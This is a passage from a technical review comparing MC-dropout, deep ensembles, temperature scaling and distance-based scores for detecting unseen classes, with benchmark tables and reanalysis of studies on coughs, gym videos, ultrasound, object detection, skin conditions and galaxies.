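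A reported tie between MC-dropout and an ensemble is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which entropy the study computed, because the mean entropy leaves out the part of the uncertainty where separately trained networks have an advantage.

### Distorted photographs are a different test

MC-dropout looks much better on the 2019 benchmark's distorted photographs. Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 80 distorted versions of the test set, covering 16 types of distortion at five strengths each. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 versions.

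| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Ordinary network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout on the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| MC-dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 |

At the median, MC-dropout is as well calibrated as the ensemble and far better calibrated than the ordinary network. The ensemble is better calibrated than MC-dropout only under heavier distortion. Ovadia and colleagues also report that dropout and ensembles were the more accurate methods at high confidence. These tests used blurred and noisy photographs of known classes rather than unseen ones, so the findings do not contradict the 2016 result.

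One benchmark tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which were not among their training classes. The ensemble's predictions had high entropy on these photographs, and predictions with temperature scaling had the highest entropy of any method tested. Temperature scaling divides every class score by one constant, fitted on held-out images from the known classes. If the constant is above 1, entropy rises on every input, including images from known classes that the network labels correctly. High entropy on house numbers therefore does not by itself show that a method separates them from known classes.

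Last-layer dropout did worse than the ordinary network on both house numbers and distorted images. This agrees with the variance formula for last-layer dropout, where the variance depends on the image only through its last-layer activations.

The original comparison left open whether MC-dropout would catch up if the training time it saved were used for a larger network. In the benchmark, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, and neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium or heavy distortion. Using more than five dropout passes helped little. Both tests used distorted images, so they are only indirect evidence about unseen classes.

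### News topics and bacteria

Two tests in the same benchmark mixed known and unseen classes and are closer to practical use than digits and letters.

Ovadia and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from twenty online discussion groups. They trained a small recurrent network on ten of the groups and held out the other ten. They call the held-out groups "shifted" data, but the classifier has no label for them, so they are unseen classes. The held-out groups are fairly similar to the known ones, since all the messages come from the same kind of forum. For unfamiliar inputs that differed more from the known groups, they used sentences from a separate large collection of English text. The ordinary network correctly labelled 95.5 percent of test messages from the known groups.

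On a mix of known and unfamiliar texts, the ensemble was by far the most accurate at a given confidence. It was also the only method with consistently higher entropy on the held-out groups. MC-dropout's entropy separated known from unfamiliar texts more clearly than the ordinary network's did, but less clearly than the ensemble's. MC-dropout used only five passes and a dropout rate of 0.1, while the ensemble used ten networks. Last-layer dropout made more confident errors than the ordinary network, especially on the distant texts.

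The other test used DNA sequences from bacteria, with 10 classes known and 60 unseen. The classifiers were about 80 percent accurate on the known classes. On the mixed test set, the ensemble again did best. MC-dropout, with a dropout rate of 0.2, did better than temperature scaling, and both did better than the ordinary network and the last-layer methods.

Even so, the best method, an ensemble, was right less than 65 percent of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9. Calibrated predictions would have been right at least 90 percent of the time. Some of the errors may have been on sequences from known bacteria, and the figure depends on how many unseen sequences were in the mix. Still, replacing MC-dropout with an ensemble did not make a high confidence threshold safe.

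Both tests confirm the practical harm that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warned of. MC-dropout improved on the ordinary network in both, but in Franchi and colleagues' repeat of the letter test, it was worse than the ordinary network at ranking letters and digits.

### Good on corrupted images, poor on new classes

Jaeger and colleagues tested this more systematically in a benchmark called FD-Shifts. They compared twelve confidence scores on convolutional networks trained on six image datasets. Three scores came from an ordinary run: the confidence, the entropy and the largest raw score before softmax. Five came from 50 dropout passes, including the mean entropy and the mutual information. The other four came from published methods that change the training, some by adding a part that estimates confidence. The benchmark did not include a deep ensemble, so its results can be used to compare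 MC-dropout with an ordinary network but not with an ensemble.

Jaeger and colleagues took some of the unseen classes from other datasets. For the rest, they held out a random 40 percent of the classes in datasets of house numbers and of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. They left misclassified inputs from known classes out of these tests, as they recommend.

Their best-known conclusion is that no published alternative beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests, whether that confidence came from the ordinary network or was averaged over dropout passes. On unseen classes, however, other scores often did better.

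The table shows AURC values for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Lower is better, and only figures in the same column are comparable. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain photographs of other objects.

| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, confidence | 0.093 | 0.226 | 0.429 | 0.198 |
| Ordinary network, largest raw score | 0.094 | 0.221 | 0.421 | 0.191 |
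| MC-dropout, predictive entropy | 0.081 | 0.224 | 0.434 | 0.199 |
| MC-dropout, mean entropy | 0.081 | 0.223 | 0.429 | 0.196 |
| MC-dropout, mutual information | 0.088 | 0.227 | 0.453 | 0.212 |

The dropout passes clearly help on corrupted images of known classes, but the advantage disappears or reverses on unseen classes. MC-dropout's confidence, which the table omits, ranked third of the twelve scores on corrupted images but tenth on both house numbers and TinyImageNet.

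The differences on house numbers look small because about three quarters of the inputs in that test came from unseen classes, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.409. Mutual information exceeds that minimum by 0.044, and ordinary confidence exceeds it by 0.020.

Mutual information ranked last on house numbers and TinyImageNet, although in theory it should be the best guide to unseen classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that their experiments don't support the usual view that each measure suits a different purpose. Mutual information probably did badly because dropout passes share most of their active weights, so their disagreement is a weak sign that a class is new. The mean entropy, which ignores that disagreement, did slightly better than the predictive entropy. Ignoring disagreement would probably be a mistake for an ensemble, whose members disagree much more.

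MC-dropout did slightly better than the ordinary network in one comparison, where house numbers were the known classes and CIFAR-10 objects the unseen ones. The second test of 2016 used the same pair of datasets. MC-dropout's predictive entropy separated correctly labelled house numbers from objects with an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.979 for the ordinary network's entropy.

### A misleading result on held-out digits

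In the test with held-out house-number digits, the AURC results alone could mislead readers about MC-dropout. Its AURC was worse than that of the ordinary network's confidence (0.164 against 0.132, where lower is better), but its AUROC between correct predictions and unseen digits was slightly higher (0.946 against 0.939).

Correct predictions made up 58.7 percent of the ordinary network's test set and 53.0 percent of MC-dropout's. The lowest possible AURC, reached with a perfect ranking, is therefore 0.100 for the ordinary network and 0.134 for MC-dropout. This difference accounts for the whole gap between their AURC scores.

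Better classification by the ordinary network is unlikely to be the cause, because both methods were 96.1 percent accurate when trained on all ten digits. Each run held out its own random set of classes, so these sets probably differed. The same effect favours MC-dropout in the wildlife photographs, where its AURC was 0.180 against 0.217 for the ordinary network, although the AUROC values were almost equal, at 0.856 and 0.855.

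### Comparing scores with the predictions held fixed

One problem is that MC-dropout and ensembles change the predicted labels as well as the confidence. In *On the performance of uncertainty estimation methods*, Cattelan and Silva object to the original ensemble comparison for this reason, arguing that a method can look better at estimating uncertainty only because it makes fewer errors.

Their remedy was to keep the predictions fixed and vary only the score used to rank them. They averaged ten dropout passes, or four separately trained networks, and took the predicted labels from that average. Then they ranked these predictions by confidence, entropy, mutual information and two measures of the variance between passes or networks. They used two large convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

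For both MC-dropout and ensembles, confidence was the best score or close to it over most of the risk-coverage curve. Averaging helped MC-dropout remove errors more effectively than the ordinary network, especially with one of the architectures, although its accuracy hardly changed. Cattelan and Silva conclude that the Bayesian interpretation is not essential for this use, and that MC-dropout is a kind of ensemble with more reliable probabilities.

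Their test images all came from known classes, so the result does not show which score is best for letters. Their objection also explains little of the gap between MC-dropout and ensembles on letters. When many inputs are letters, a better digit classifier hardly helps, so a large gap must come mainly from differences in how many letters each method accepts.

### A pretrained transformer

All the networks discussed so far were trained only on the known classes. Many systems now start from a model pretrained on a much larger dataset. FD-Shifts includes one such case, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on the known classes. It dates from 2022 and is small by current standards, so the figures are historical, but they show that better ranking and lower confidence are separate achievements.

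In the next table, the known classes are those of CIFAR-10 and the unseen inputs are house numbers. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. Jaeger and colleagues report the AUROC and the ECE, but the last column is an estimate derived from the ECE.

| Network and method | AUROC | ECE on the mixture | Estimated mean confidence on house numbers |
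|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ordinary | 0.958 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Convolutional network, MC-dropout | 0.943 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Pretrained transformer, ordinary | 0.988 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Pretrained transformer, MC-dropout | 0.976 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The mixture leaves out misclassified photographs, so every known input in it has a correct prediction, and those predictions cannot push average confidence above accuracy. Any excess confidence must come from the house numbers, which are about three quarters of the inputs. If confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every bin, dividing the ECE by the share of house numbers gives a minimum for their mean confidence.

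Pretraining improved the ranking but also raised the model's confidence in its errors. The transformer labeled house numbers as classes such as "frog" or "truck" with an average confidence of about 0.92, and real frogs and trucks with a confidence even closer to 1. A threshold of 0.9 would probably accept most of the house numbers, while a threshold very close to 1 could reject most of them. Using a threshold that close to 1 requires the 64-bit arithmetic that Jaeger and colleagues recommend.

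MC-dropout had the opposite effect. In both networks, it lowered the average confidence on house numbers by roughly a tenth and separated them less well from known classes. For the convolutional network, the ordinary and averaged scores both came from training with dropout, so averaging the passes at test time is the likely cause. Averaging also lowered confidence on some correctly labelled photographs, enough to make their scores overlap more with those of the house numbers. The two transformers are harder to compare because the ordinary one was trained without dropout and at a much lower learning rate.

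On other unseen classes, the transformer's results with MC-dropout were mixed. Its AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.961 against CIFAR-100 and rose from 0.953 to 0.958 against TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, so its classes were new to the final classifier but not to the pretrained model. A high score on this kind of test may partly reflect pretraining, and it could be lower for objects that were also missing from the pretraining data.

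## What happens in health, fitness and scientific applications

In the benchmarks, researchers chose the unseen classes, and errors such as labelling a house number "frog" were harmless. Health monitors, exercise-coaching systems and telescope surveys receive unfamiliar inputs whether or not anyone planned for them, and their confident errors have practical consequences. Some of these systems also have a correct answer available for an unfamiliar input, which changes how the figures should be interpreted.

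### False coughs with low entropy

Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, studied a network that classifies short recordings as "cough" or "not a cough". They tested it, without changing its trained weights, on 12,161 recordings from Coswara, a collection that volunteers recorded on their own devices. About 22 percent of the recordings were coughs. The network labels a recording "cough" when it gives that class a probability of at least 0.7.

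In patients with asthma and other chronic lung diseases, coughing can increase several days before an attack. Counting another sound as a cough is worse than missing a cough, because it distorts the trend that a doctor reads instead of just removing one data point.

The network was right on 78.2 percent of recordings, but only 50.6 percent of its predicted coughs were real. It found 82.8 percent of the 2,704 real coughs, so it must have reported about 4,430 in total. This overcount probably varies, because unfamiliar sounds made up over 40 percent of the predicted coughs. That would make it harder to tell whether a patient was getting worse than if the overcount were constant. Solkhan and colleagues also say that these sounds outnumbered the real coughs, which doesn't fit their figure of 50.6 percent. One person listened to 186 of the false coughs and found that 61 percent involved speech,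 mostly people saying letters or counting. A patient who talked more than usual could therefore appear to cough more.

Predictive entropy from MC-dropout with 20 passes was not useful for identifying errors, as it averaged 0.451 nats on wrong predictions and 0.571 on right ones. When Solkhan and colleagues kept only the lowest-entropy half of the predictions, accuracy fell from 78.2 to 60.4 percent, so the discarded half must have been about 96 percent right. On a cleaner collection of environmental sounds, the same step lowered accuracy from 97.2 to 95.3 percent.

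Unlike the failure with letters, this one comes from the ranking, which tended to put wrong answers ahead of right ones. An entropy of 0.451 in a two-class problem corresponds to a probability of about 0.83, which is far from certainty.

"Not a cough" is the correct answer for speech, silence or a slamming door, even if the training audio contained nothing like them. This is therefore also not a pure test of unseen classes, and the mixture formula does not apply.

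### Does the 0.7 threshold cause the inversion?

Two-class entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5 and is 0.611 nats at both 0.3 and 0.7. Every predicted cough has a cough probability of at least 0.7, so its entropy is at most 0.611 nats. Recordings with a cough probability between 0.3 and 0.7 have higher entropy, and the network labels all of them "not a cough".

The most uncertain predictions are all "not a cough" answers, and the published figures imply that about 94 percent of all such answers were correct.

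This could explain most of the fall in accuracy. Suppose the low-entropy half contained all of the roughly 4,430 predicted coughs, plus about 1,650 "not a cough" answers of average accuracy. Its accuracy would be 62.4 percent, close to the 60.4 percent that Solkhan and colleagues measured. They do not report the average entropy for each answer, so this is only a plausible reconstruction.

A threshold of 0.5 would probably weaken the inversion. Recordings with a cough probability between 0.5 and 0.7 would become predicted coughs, and if most of them are other sounds, they would add errors with high entropy. The entropy would then look more informative, although the network would make more mistakes. The lower threshold would not correct a voice that the network calls a cough with a probability of 0.95. The dropout passes don't help with such errors either, because their mutual information was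 nearly zero for both right and wrong predictions.

The threshold also explains a result that Solkhan and colleagues credit to calibration. They applied temperature scaling with a constant of 8.57 and moved the threshold to 0.54, and accuracy rose to 82.9 percent. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the predictions, and a threshold of 0.54 after scaling equals about 0.80 before it. The whole gain therefore came from a stricter threshold, which removed about 920 false cough detections and 340 correct ones.

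### A distance score and a cutoff that failed

Solkhan and colleagues had more success with Mahalanobis distance, which here measures how far a recording's internal features lie from those of correctly detected coughs. Among the 3,168 coughs that the network predicted at the stricter threshold, this distance separated false coughs from real ones with an AUROC of 0.86. A cutoff that kept 90 percent of the real coughs removed 65 percent of the false ones, raising the share of predictions that were real from 59.9 to 79.5 percent. The system would then report 2,149 coughs, about a fifth too few.

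There is no AUROC for MC-dropout to compare with the 0.86, which covers only predicted coughs. Solkhan and colleagues found the inverted entropy across both answers together, so entropy might do better among predicted coughs than its overall result suggests.

The 90 percent cutoff was chosen with access to the test labels. A cutoff chosen without them, on the other half of Coswara, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 82.0 percent on that half but only 34.3 percent on the test half, where it rejected most of the real coughs. The mean distance for real coughs was 30.8 in the half used to choose the cutoff and 44.7 in the test half.

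Solkhan and colleagues attribute the gap to using the same coughs to define the reference and choose the cutoff. They also take it as a sign that such settings do not carry over between distributions. Overfitting alone could produce a gap of this size. The squared distance, averaged over the recordings that define the reference, equals the number of features, so with a mean distance of 30.8, there were probably roughly a thousand features. If the first half supplied about 1,900 coughs, as the test half did, that is very little data for estimating how a thousand features vary together. With normally distributed features, the average squared distance would then be about twice as large for new coughs from the same distribution as for the reference coughs. The measured distances correspond to a ratio of about 2.1.

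A third set of recordings, used only to choose the cutoff, would probably have prevented most of this failure, but it would not have protected the system from new microphones or new kinds of noise.

### Gym videos and a risk that could not fall

Khanal and Zhou (2026), in *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, trained a network to recognise 120 actions from the three-dimensional positions of body joints. They then applied it to 29,005 exercise sequences from ordinary gym videos and measured its wrong predictions. They did not measure injuries, but in their view confident, wrong advice from a digital coach during a heavy barbell lift can lead to injury, while staying silent does no harm.

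MC-dropout was the weakest of the methods for which they list an AUROC between the original recordings and the gym sequences:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MC-dropout, predictive entropy, 20 passes | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 |
| Ordinary network, confidence | 0.94 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble of three networks | 0.98 |

Averaging dropout passes separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs less well than one ordinary run did, as in Franchi and colleagues' repeat of the letter test.

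In the paper, when MC-dropout answered only on the half of the gym sequences it was more certain about, 99.4 percent of its answers were wrong. This is mostly because the classifier's accuracy on the gym data was only 1.6 percent. Ranking the sequences by certainty at random would have given an error rate of 98.4 percent, and even a perfect ranking, with every correct answer in the accepted half, would have given 96.8 percent.

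Taken literally, 99.4 percent means MC-dropout ranked the gym predictions slightly worse than chance. Another table in the paper gives 98.2 percent for the unadapted network, which is slightly better than chance. Differences this small are little evidence for or against any method.

The calculation also leaves out the familiar recordings, so it does not describe mixed inputs. Suppose half the inputs were recordings of the original kind, on which the network was 63.2 percent accurate, and half were gym sequences. A score that ranked every familiar recording above every gym sequence would have a risk of 36.8 percent at 50 percent coverage, even if it ordered the gym sequences at random. The ensemble might come close to this, since its AUROC was 0.98. On gym sequences alone, its risk was 99.4 percent, the same as MC-dropout's. For a system that receives both kinds of input, it matters how well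 the score separates them. The network is unsuitable for a gym-only coach, whatever uncertainty score is used.

It is unclear whether the gym exercises had a correct label at all. Khanal and Zhou explain how they converted 17 joints in a flat image to the 25 joints the network expects, but they don't describe matching the 99 exercise categories to the 120 training labels. They describe the gym data as the same actions in a different setting, and their second test set, UCF101, as entirely new actions. Yet they report an accuracy of about 1 percent on UCF101, with 96 percent on one kind of acrobatic movement.

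Accuracy on entirely new actions should have been zero. It may have been higher because the program compared label numbers that mean different things in the two datasets. Chance agreement would then give an accuracy near 1 in 120, or 0.8 percent. A single category whose number happened to match the network's usual answer could account for nearly all the correct predictions, since 96 percent of one category in 101 is about 1 percent overall. If the gym videos had the same label mismatch, the risk would stay near 100 percent at every coverage level, regardless of the uncertainty method.

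Further training on gym videos raised the accuracy to 27.0 percent and lowered the risk at half coverage to 68.2 percent. At that accuracy, a random ranking would give a risk of 73 percent and a perfect one 46 percent, so the ranking had become somewhat useful. But the network had now been trained on the gym labels, so the exercises were no longer unseen classes.

### Breast scans in a system for arteries

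The strongest evidence in MC-dropout's favour comes from a 2025 ultrasound study by Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues, *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*. They trained networks to classify images of the carotid artery, in the neck, as low or high cardiovascular risk. They then added 780 breast scans, which belong to neither class. MC-dropout's uncertainty separated carotid images from breast scans with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for an ensemble.

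This result is a clear exception to the pattern in the other studies, and it shows that MC-dropout can detect foreign images well. It is weaker evidence that MC-dropout is better than an ensemble, because the two systems had little in common. For MC-dropout, Sarafi and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained three new layers on top, with a dropout rate of 0.35. For the ensemble, they took three different architectures and trained them further on the carotid images. They measured the ensemble's uncertainty with entropy but give no formula for MC-dropout's.

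The high dropout rate may have helped. In Verdoja and Kyrki's single-layer model, that rate gives a layer of 256 units, the narrowest of the three, relative noise of 4.6 percent, about twice the figure for the digit classifier. The fixed network may also have helped, if further training on arteries made the ensemble's members lose features that distinguish one organ from another. The study tested neither explanation.

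MC-dropout gives a doctor good warning when the input is a breast scan, but that is an easy case, and a clinic that examines necks will seldom submit one. A more likely danger is a confident "low risk" prediction for a patient who is about to have a stroke, and MC-dropout gives poor warning of such errors. On the carotid test images, its uncertainty separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, against 0.75 for the ensemble. The underlying classifier was also weak, separating high-risk from low-risk patients with an AUROC of 0.60.

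### Objects that a detector should ignore

An object detector draws boxes around the things in an image and names them. Like the cough classifier, it can respond correctly to something unfamiliar, in this case by leaving it unmarked. If it names the object wrongly, a robot or self-driving car may act on wrong information about what is in its way.

In *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) say they were the first to apply MC-dropout to object detection. They took a detector trained on everyday photographs and tested it on 30,000 computer-generated images of rooms containing 182 kinds of object, 100 of which the detector had no label for. They ran the detector up to 42 times with dropout, grouped boxes that overlapped almost exactly, averaged the class probabilities in each group, and rejected groups with high entropy.

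The ordinary detector gave unknown objects a known label 18,331 times. With ten dropout passes and an entropy limit that produced the same F1 score, the number fell to 8,225.

Dropout accounted for only part of this improvement. A single run of the ordinary detector, with an entropy limit and no dropout, achieved more than half of it, reducing the errors to 12,638 at a slightly higher F1 score. The benefit also depended on the limit. When Miller and colleagues set it for the highest F1 score, the version with 42 passes found 27.8 percent of known objects instead of 16.5 percent, but it mislabelled unknown objects 32,034 times. Some of these errors may be repeats, because the researchers counted each group of boxes separately and one object often produced several groups.

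Some of the 100 unknown classes may also have appeared without labels in the training photographs, where the detector would have learned to ignore them. In *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) addressed this in two of their three tests by removing every training image that contained a held-out class. The third test used objects that a person held up to a humanoid robot. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct detections from mislabelled unknown objects. All results use the RetinaNet detector.

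| Method and score | 15 known, 5 unknown classes | 50 known, 30 unknown classes | Objects shown to a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector, confidence | 0.818 | 0.839 | 0.732 |
| Ordinary detector, entropy | 0.814 | 0.801 | 0.766 |
| MC-dropout (BayesOD), confidence | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.710 |
| MC-dropout (BayesOD), entropy | 0.782 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Ensemble of five, confidence | 0.830 | 0.844 | 0.720 |
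| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.736 |
| Model of the known classes' scores (GMM-Det) | 0.873 | 0.910 | 0.922 |

MC-dropout beat both the ordinary detector and the ensemble in every test when the better of its two scores was used. This is the second exception to the ensemble's usual lead. But the better score was confidence in the first test and entropy in the other two, and the worse score sometimes did worse than the ordinary detector. A user without labelled examples of unknown objects cannot tell which score to use. BayesOD also merges overlapping boxes in its own way, so dropout may not be responsible for the whole gain.

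Dhamija and colleagues, however, had found that MC-dropout made another detector, Faster R-CNN, perform worse when unknown objects were present, and the 2021 paper left that combination out. Speed is a further obstacle for a moving robot. BayesOD took 357 milliseconds per image, compared with 44 for the ordinary detector and 51 for GMM-Det, a method needing only one run that Miller and Sünderhauf's group proposed in the same paper.

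### Rare diseases and rare galaxies

In medicine, unknown inputs often come from patients with uncommon diseases. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from 17 clinical sites in California and Hawaii. The known classes were the 26 most common skin conditions, which accounted for about 80 percent of cases. The other 20 percent covered hundreds of conditions, and the dataset contained 199 of them, some with a single case.

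The test set had 1,192 cases of the known conditions and 937 cases of 65 rare conditions absent from training. None of the 26 labels is correct for a rare condition. The harm from a confident prediction of eczema depends on what the patient really has, so Roy and colleagues gave each rare condition a risk level based on the worst complications it can cause if untreated.

The main comparison shows how hard unseen classes are to detect, although it does not include MC-dropout. Confidence separated known from rare conditions with an AUROC of 0.72, far below the 0.94 that an ordinary network reached on letters. Mahalanobis distance, which worked best on the coughs, reached only 0.68. The best single network reached 0.79, helped by training on 68 other rare conditions as examples of what to reject.

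At a threshold that handled 95 percent of one group correctly, plain confidence mishandled 81 percent of the other. This could mean two things, and the system would be of little use in a clinic either way. If it accepts 95 percent of the known conditions and 81 percent of the rare ones, then with a fifth of cases rare and the network 69 percent accurate on the known conditions, the threshold raises accuracy from 55 percent to at most 60. If it instead rejects 95 percent of the rare conditions and 81 percent of the known ones, it answers on only about 16 percent of all cases.

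A public contest in 2019 posed a similar problem with close-up images of skin lesions. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021), the training images covered eight classes and the test images included a ninth, "Other". One team's average accuracy across the classes fell when it added a detector for new classes, presumably because the detector also rejected lesions that the classifier had recognised.

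Astronomers also encounter many kinds of rare cases. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) sorted telescope images of galaxies into nine shapes and held out four groups, including irregular and merging galaxies. The held-out groups made up 22 percent of the test images, and none of the nine labels was for a merger. The harm from a wrong label here is scientific rather than physical. The surveys are too large for people to check, so a merger confidently labeled "round" may never be re-examined.

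Prakash and colleagues tested MC-dropout only on a network that bases its class probabilities on distances to a learned centre for each class. In an ordinary network without dropout passes, the entropies of known and held-out galaxies overlapped heavily. The distance-based network separated the two groups much better, and adding 50 dropout passes preserved the separation. The study therefore does not show how well MC-dropout works alone.

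The paper credits dropout with further reducing calibration error, but the expected calibration error it reports rose from 0.0026 for the distance-based network to 0.0033 after dropout was added. The ordinary network's error was 0.0095. These values probably describe only the known shapes, because the same networks were 97 to 98 percent accurate, which would be impossible if the held-out galaxies were included.

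The known galaxies were also unusually clear examples. For several shapes, Prakash and colleagues used only images on which at least 93 percent of volunteer classifiers agreed. A full survey also contains many ambiguous galaxies, which would make it harder to pick out the mergers by their entropy.

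## Ways to lower confidence on unseen classes or to reject them

If a classifier makes near-certain errors on unseen classes, its users can try to lower its confidence on them or add a separate test that rejects them. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, including most of the common remedies, using a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on ImageNet. The "near" unseen classes resemble the known ones, while the "far" ones, such as close-ups of textures, look quite different. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing known from unseen classes for five of the methods.

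| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| MC-dropout | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

MC-dropout was worse than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and about equal to it on ImageNet. The other methods usually helped, but no method in the table reached 0.8 on the near classes of ImageNet.

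### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give a short recipe for training a deep ensemble.

1. Choose a loss based on a proper scoring rule, which means that its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The usual cross-entropy loss qualifies, and so does the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer.
2. Start $M$ networks from different random weights. The default is five.
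3. Train each network on the whole training set, in its own random order. Adversarial training is optional, with each input value shifted by 1 percent of its range.
4. Average the class probabilities at test time.

They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, which made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct training examples.

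The scoring rule is averaged over the training distribution, so it improves the probabilities on digits. Any benefit on letters must come mainly from the networks' random starting weights. Training pushes all the networks towards the same answers on digits but doesn't constrain their answers on letters, so each network extrapolates differently. Mukhoti and colleagues describe these extrapolations as arbitrary and attribute an ensemble's uncertainty on OOD inputs to the resulting disagreement. Dropout passes are small variations on a single network's extrapolation, so they can all agree on inputs where separate networks would disagree.

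Each network in a good ensemble can be as overconfident as MC-dropout. The averaged prediction can still be uncertain about a letter simply because the networks confidently predict different classes. Mukhoti and colleagues also prove that if two inputs have about the same predictive entropy, but the networks disagree clearly more about one of them, at least one network has lower entropy on the input with more disagreement than on the other. A developer who trains five networks and keeps only the most accurate one therefore loses the ensemble's protection against overconfidence.

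Ensembles fail when their networks give the same wrong label. Suppose every network puts all its probability on one label for a particular letter, and a fixed share of all possible training runs would produce a network that labels it a 3.

| Share of training runs that produce "3" | Chance that all of 5 networks say "3" | Chance that all of 10 say "3" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
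| 99% | 95% | 90% |

For letters in the bottom row, a larger ensemble hardly helps, because its average prediction approaches 99 percent "3". The bar-shaped letter I, on which the original ensemble agreed most, is probably a similar case, mistaken for the digit 1.

Training, storage and running time grow in proportion to the number of networks, $M$, while the benefit levels off. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested on the known classes of ImageNet and found an error rate of 22.2 percent with one network, 19.1 percent with five and 18.7 percent with ten, so five networks achieved nearly 90 percent of the improvement that ten did.

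Developers who start from a pretrained model should check that the networks in their ensemble differ. Hofman and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch but started the ImageNet network from standard pretrained weights. If every member of the ImageNet ensemble started from those weights, the ensemble lacked the different random starts that the method requires. This might explain why it improved so little on the near classes, although it improved more on the far classes.

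### More passes or a higher dropout rate

Increasing the number of dropout passes is the easiest change to MC-dropout but, as noted earlier, it only brings the average closer to its limit. If $m_k$ is that limit for class $k$ and $s_k$ the standard deviation between passes, the average over $T$ independent passes has

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar p_k] = m_k, \qquad \text{sd}(\bar p_k) = \frac{s_k}{\sqrt{T}}$$

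Going from 10 passes to 1,000 makes the random error ten times smaller, but $m_k$ stays the same.

The entropy that extra passes can add also has an exact limit. The expected entropy is the mean entropy of the single passes when there is one pass, and the entropy of the probabilities $m_k$ when the number of passes is unlimited. The difference is the mutual information with unlimited passes, which cannot exceed the entropy of $m_k$. For a letter where that entropy is 0.05 nats, going from one pass to a million therefore adds at most 0.05 nats on average.

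A higher dropout rate changes the average because the passes differ more, as the formula for a single linear layer showed. But it doesn't reliably remove the near-certain errors. Phan (2018), in *Improve Uncertainty Estimation for Unknown Classes in Bayesian Neural Networks*, used dropout rates of 0.5 and 0.25 in a digit classifier and averaged 100 passes, but MC-dropout alone still gave many confident digit predictions on pictures of clothing.

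Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, put dropout at a rate of 0.5 before the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network. The mutual information of 20 passes separated known from OOD inputs with an average AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.867 for the confidence of an ordinary network. This gain is small and may not come from dropout at test time, because the dropout network was also more accurate on CIFAR-10 (93 percent, compared with 87 percent for the ordinary one).

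A developer could also let training choose the rate, but then the rate depends only on the known classes.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which did well on distorted photographs in the 2019 benchmark, puts a single constant $T$, the temperature, into the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j / T)}$$

$T$ now stands for the temperature, not the number of passes. The developer picks the value of $T$ that gives the highest probability to the correct labels of held-out images from the known classes. A value above 1 lowers every confidence without changing any predicted label. The method adds only one parameter and takes almost no computing time.

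For a letter whose top score exceeds each of the other nine by 12, the confidence is 0.99994. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.978, and a temperature of 3 lowers it to 0.86. But the confidence for a digit with the same scores falls by the same amount, because the method does not learn which inputs are unfamiliar. If the network is already calibrated on digits, the best temperature is about 1 and its confidence on letters hardly changes.

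With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose image A's top score exceeds one rival class's score by 2 and the rest by a very large margin, while image B's top score exceeds each of its nine rivals' scores by 4.3. At a temperature of 1, B's confidence is slightly higher, at 0.89 against 0.88. At a temperature of 2, B's confidence falls to 0.49 and A's only to 0.73, because all nine of B's rival classes gain probability.

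This reordering may be a reason for the gains from temperature scaling in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, but it can also do harm. They measured how well each method finds errors on the known classes of ImageNet by averaging accuracy over all rejection rates. Temperature scaling lowered that average from 0.927 to 0.914. Since temperature scaling cannot change a label, it must have ranked the errors less well if both figures come from the same trained networks.

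### Combining calibration with an ensemble

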